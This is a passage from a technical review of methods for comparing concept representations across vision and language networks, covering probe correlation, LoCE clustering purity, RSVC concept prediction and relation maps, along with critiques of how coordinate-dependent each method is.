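If two networks each have a "striped" probe, one can run both networks on the same photographs and correlate the probes' scores, even if the networks' activations have nothing else in common. The scores don't depend on either network's coordinates, so the correlation doesn't either. Comparing only how the probes rank the photographs also removes differences in how they scale their scores.

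Translating whole activations from one network to the other is riskier. With 500 photographs and activations of 768 entries, a linear regression can usually reproduce the second network's activations exactly, whatever they are, because there are more entries than photographs. A vector exists for any mask of a single photograph for a similar reason. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and co-authors that, when entries outnumber photographs, no similarity measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation can tell two networks apart. Testing the translation on new photographs avoids the problem. Any match is also shown only for the kind of photographs used, since two networks can agree on street scenes and differ on X-rays.

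Networks can also be compared by their neighbourhoods. For each photograph, one lists the most similar photographs according to each network and counts how many the lists share. This works for activations of any length, but the result depends on the coordinates. For example, (1.2, 0) is nearer to the origin than (1, −1), but applying A moves the points to (1.2, 0) and (0, −1), which makes the second nearer.

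Finally, one can make the same change in both networks and compare the outcomes, provided the change is defined in a way that applies to both. For example, one can add the difference between a network's mean activations for striped and plain photographs, or replace one photograph's whole activation with another's. Moving the activations by five units is not the same change in both networks, because the units differ. Even within one model, Yao and colleagues note, two common steering methods scale their vectors differently, so the same coefficient produces different changes.

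### Purity, separation and retrieval in six vision networks

Mikriukov and colleagues compare six networks by how well their single-image concept vectors (LoCEs) group by concept. They cluster the vectors of all concepts together, splitting each cluster until more than 80% of it belongs to one concept or it contains less than 5% of the vectors. With V as the set of all vectors, Q as a cluster and V_C as the vectors of concept C, the purity is

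purity = (1/|V|) · Σ_Q max over C of |Q ∩ V_C|

Suppose one cluster contains six cars, three trucks and a bus, and another contains nine cats and a dog. Cars and cats, the most common concepts in their clusters, account for 15 of the 20 vectors, so the purity is 0.75. The table gives the average purity over 50 random samples at three depths. SWIN has no result at the first depth.

| Network | MS COCO, middle | MS COCO, deep | MS COCO, last | PASCAL VOC, middle | PASCAL VOC, deep | PASCAL VOC, last |
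|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| DETR | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| ViT | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| SWIN | – | 0.46 | 0.61 | – | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The ranking of the networks depends on the layer. On both sets of photographs, DETR has the highest purity of the six networks at the second depth and the lowest at the third. The four classifiers are purest in their last tested layer, while the two detectors are purest one tested layer earlier. However, DETR's last tested layer is the end of its encoder, which a decoder follows, so it is not a natural counterpart to the last layer of a classifier.

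Purity is higher on PASCAL VOC in 16 of the 17 layers, which Mikriukov and colleagues attribute to its simpler photographs. PASCAL VOC also produced more clusters, about 24 to 28 compared with 17 to 21. Smaller clusters tend to be purer even if the vectors are random, so cluster size may explain part of the difference.

Separation measures how far one concept's vectors are from another's:

separation(C) = smallest distance from C to any other concept / mean distance within C

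separation(C, D) = smallest distance between C and D / largest distance within C and D combined

In all six networks, the pairwise version was low among cars, trucks and buses, between buses and trains, and between cats and dogs. Other pairs were close only in some networks. For example, boats and elephants were close in EfficientNet, SWIN and MobileNetV3, perhaps because both appear near water.

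The smallest distance is a fragile measure because it depends on a single pair of vectors. Mikriukov and colleagues found vehicles in MS COCO labeled both "car" and "truck", with nearly the same outline for each label. The car and truck vectors for such a vehicle are nearly identical, which brings the separation close to zero in any network. The agreement among the six networks on cars and trucks may therefore be partly due to the shared labels.

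The retrieval score uses each of the 3,212 vectors as a query and ranks the others by distance:

mAP@k = average over queries q of (1/r_q) · Σ P_q(i)·rel_q(i), for i from 1 to k

Here rel_q(i) is 1 if the i-th result shows the query's concept and 0 otherwise, and P_q(i) is the share of correct results among the first i. The paper defines r_q as the number of relevant items, presumably among the k results. If results 1, 2 and 4 out of five are correct, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92. However, a correct first result followed by four wrong ones would score a perfect 1. More than 20% of the nearest neighbours belonged to a different concept. The scores fell as k grew. As with purity, the last layer was usually best in classifiers, while an earlier layer was often best in detectors.

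Separation and retrieval use Euclidean distances, and purity counts labels within clusters formed from those distances, so all three scores depend on the coordinates. Rotating the fitted vectors or multiplying them all by the same number changes none of the scores, but stretching some entries more than others can change all of them. Rotating the *activations* before the fit, however, would lead to different vectors, because AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately. The scores are therefore only certain to stay the same when the entries are reordered or their signs are flipped.

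Some of the gap between SWIN's 0.61 and MobileNetV3's 0.30 could therefore come from the scales of their activations. One could check this by rescaling each network's activations to have equal variance in every direction, refitting the vectors, and seeing whether the ranking holds.

### Predicting one network's concepts from another's activations

A single similarity score doesn't reveal *which* concepts two networks share. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, address this with a method called RSVC. For each object class, they cut photographs into patches and factorise the activations A₁ of the first network into ten concepts:

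A₁ ≈ U₁·W₁

W₁ holds the directions of the concepts, and U₁ holds the strength of each concept in each patch. The method then tries to predict these strengths from the second network's activations for the same patches, by minimising

(1/n) Σ (A₂·M − U₁)² + λ·‖M‖₁

over the weights M. The penalty on the sum of absolute weights sets most of them to zero. The similarity of a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths on new photographs.

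Predicting from all of A₂ is better than matching the concepts of the two networks one to one. One factorisation may combine a dog's ears and snout into a single concept that the other splits in two, even though both networks encode the same information.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method on two ResNet-18 networks that they had deliberately trained to differ. Both learned to recognise birds from photographs, some of which had a pink square pasted onto them. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of one duck, the common eider. For the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it did not help identify any of them. The method detected this difference. The first network had a concept for the square, which the second network's activations predicted with a correlation of about 0.0. Two other eider concepts, for the plumage and the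 water, had high similarity.

However, the penalty makes a low score hard to interpret in ordinary networks. RSVC standardises every entry, so rescaling individual entries doesn't change the score, but mixing them does. Suppose a concept is spread evenly over 512 independent entries, the number in ResNet-18's last hidden layer. Each entry then has a correlation of 1/√512 = 0.044 with the concept. With λ = 0.1, the printed formula sets every weight to zero if no entry's correlation exceeds 0.05, so RSVC would miss a concept that an unpenalised probe could recover perfectly. If the activations are rotated so that the concept occupies one entry, the score is 1. This is an extreme case, but repeating the regression with a ridge penalty would show whether a concept is missing or just spread out.

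Across four pairs of networks, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. One exception was a ResNet-50 concept for hands lifting a barbell. The predictions from a small vision transformer were too high for weight plates and too low for people.

Fine-tuning the same model twice gives a reference point for the similarity scores. Two copies of DINO, a transformer pretrained without labels, had an average similarity of 0.89 after fine-tuning on birds with different random seeds. DINO and MAE, which was pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images, averaged 0.80 when fine-tuned with the same seed, and this held for both seeds. The different pretraining therefore lowered the score by only 0.09. The study doesn't include an untrained network, which would be a useful further baseline because patches of sky and patches of feathers may be easy to tell apart in almost any network.

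The study also includes a causal test, which replaces the strengths of one concept in the first network with the second network's predictions, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the first network. For concepts that were important to the first network's decision, worse predictions changed its output more. This shows that the differences affect the first network, but not whether the second network uses the concept, because the test doesn't use the second network's output.

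Matching layers between models is as hard here as it is when comparing purities. In a quicker version of the method, roughly the first 25 of the tested ResNet-50 layers were most similar to the first four blocks of the small transformer. Pairing the layers halfway through each network would therefore compare quite different stages of processing.

### Relation maps in three language models

Hernandez and colleagues repeated their experiments with relation maps (LREs) in GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. The matrices themselves can't be compared across models because a map has 1,600 rows in GPT-2-XL, 4,096 in GPT-J, and 5,120 in LLaMA-13B. Researchers can instead compare how well each map agrees with its own model.

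This score is well suited to comparing models because it doesn't depend on the coordinates of their intermediate activations. If a model's activations change from s to A·s, its Jacobian changes from W to W·A⁻¹, and the product W·s stays the same. The editing test lacks this property because it inverts only the strongest channels of W, which depend on the coordinates.

The scores follow a similar pattern across relations in all three models, which is good evidence that the method isn't specific to one model. It is weaker evidence that the models store facts in similar ways, because the relations differ in ways that would affect any model. In the selection from GPT-J shown earlier, the four relations with fewer than 60 distinct answers all had much higher agreement than the three with more than 160. Counting the answers in the dataset is therefore enough to separate the high-agreement relations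 in this selection from the low-agreement ones.

The subjects also differ between models, because Hernandez and colleagues keep only the facts each model completes correctly. They also choose β separately for each model. A stricter comparison would use the facts all three models complete correctly, and correlate the scores only among relations with a similar number of answers. It could also check whether the maps fail on the same subjects and produce the same wrong answers.

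Two models could have similar scores for different reasons. Relation maps work in both OLMo-3-7B and GPT-J, but Rohweder's group could predict agreement from what a subject's activation makes prominent much better in OLMo-3-7B than in GPT-J. What explains the maps' success in OLMo-3-7B may therefore explain much less of it in GPT-J.

### A method that transfers and a concept that is shared

Repeating an experiment on several models is the right way to show that a method works on them, but showing that the models represent a concept alike requires comparing them directly on shared inputs. Ostrow's team, for example, found in four language models that the average Jacobian differs from the individual ones. This finding clearly isn't limited to one model, but it would hold even if the four had no concept in common.

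Explanations that agree across models can still be unfaithful. If nearly all photographs of boats show water, the "boat" probes of two networks may both learn to detect water. Their scores will then correlate almost perfectly on ordinary photographs, but both will be wrong about a boat on a trailer. Adding four more networks wouldn't help if they all get the same photographs, outlines and fitting procedure, because their errors wouldn't be independent. Photographs of boats out of water, or of water without boats, would expose the error, as would a causal test in each network.

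The two networks trained with pink squares differ, so a faithful explanation of one should not match the other. Disagreement between their explanations is therefore not evidence against either one.

Varying the data and the network separately shows how much of the agreement between two networks' probes comes from the data. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied only the data, using cosines to compare one network's concept vectors from two collections of photographs. Cosines can't compare vectors from different networks, but the correlation between the probes' scores on a third collection can be used in both cases. If scores agree closely across networks when the probes are trained on the same photographs, but differ within one network when the photographs change, the agreement mostly reflects the photographs. A second control is to train probes in both networks on the same wrong labels, such as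 outlines from other pictures, and measure how well their scores agree on new images. Agreement between probes trained on the correct labels is evidence of a shared concept only if it exceeds this level.
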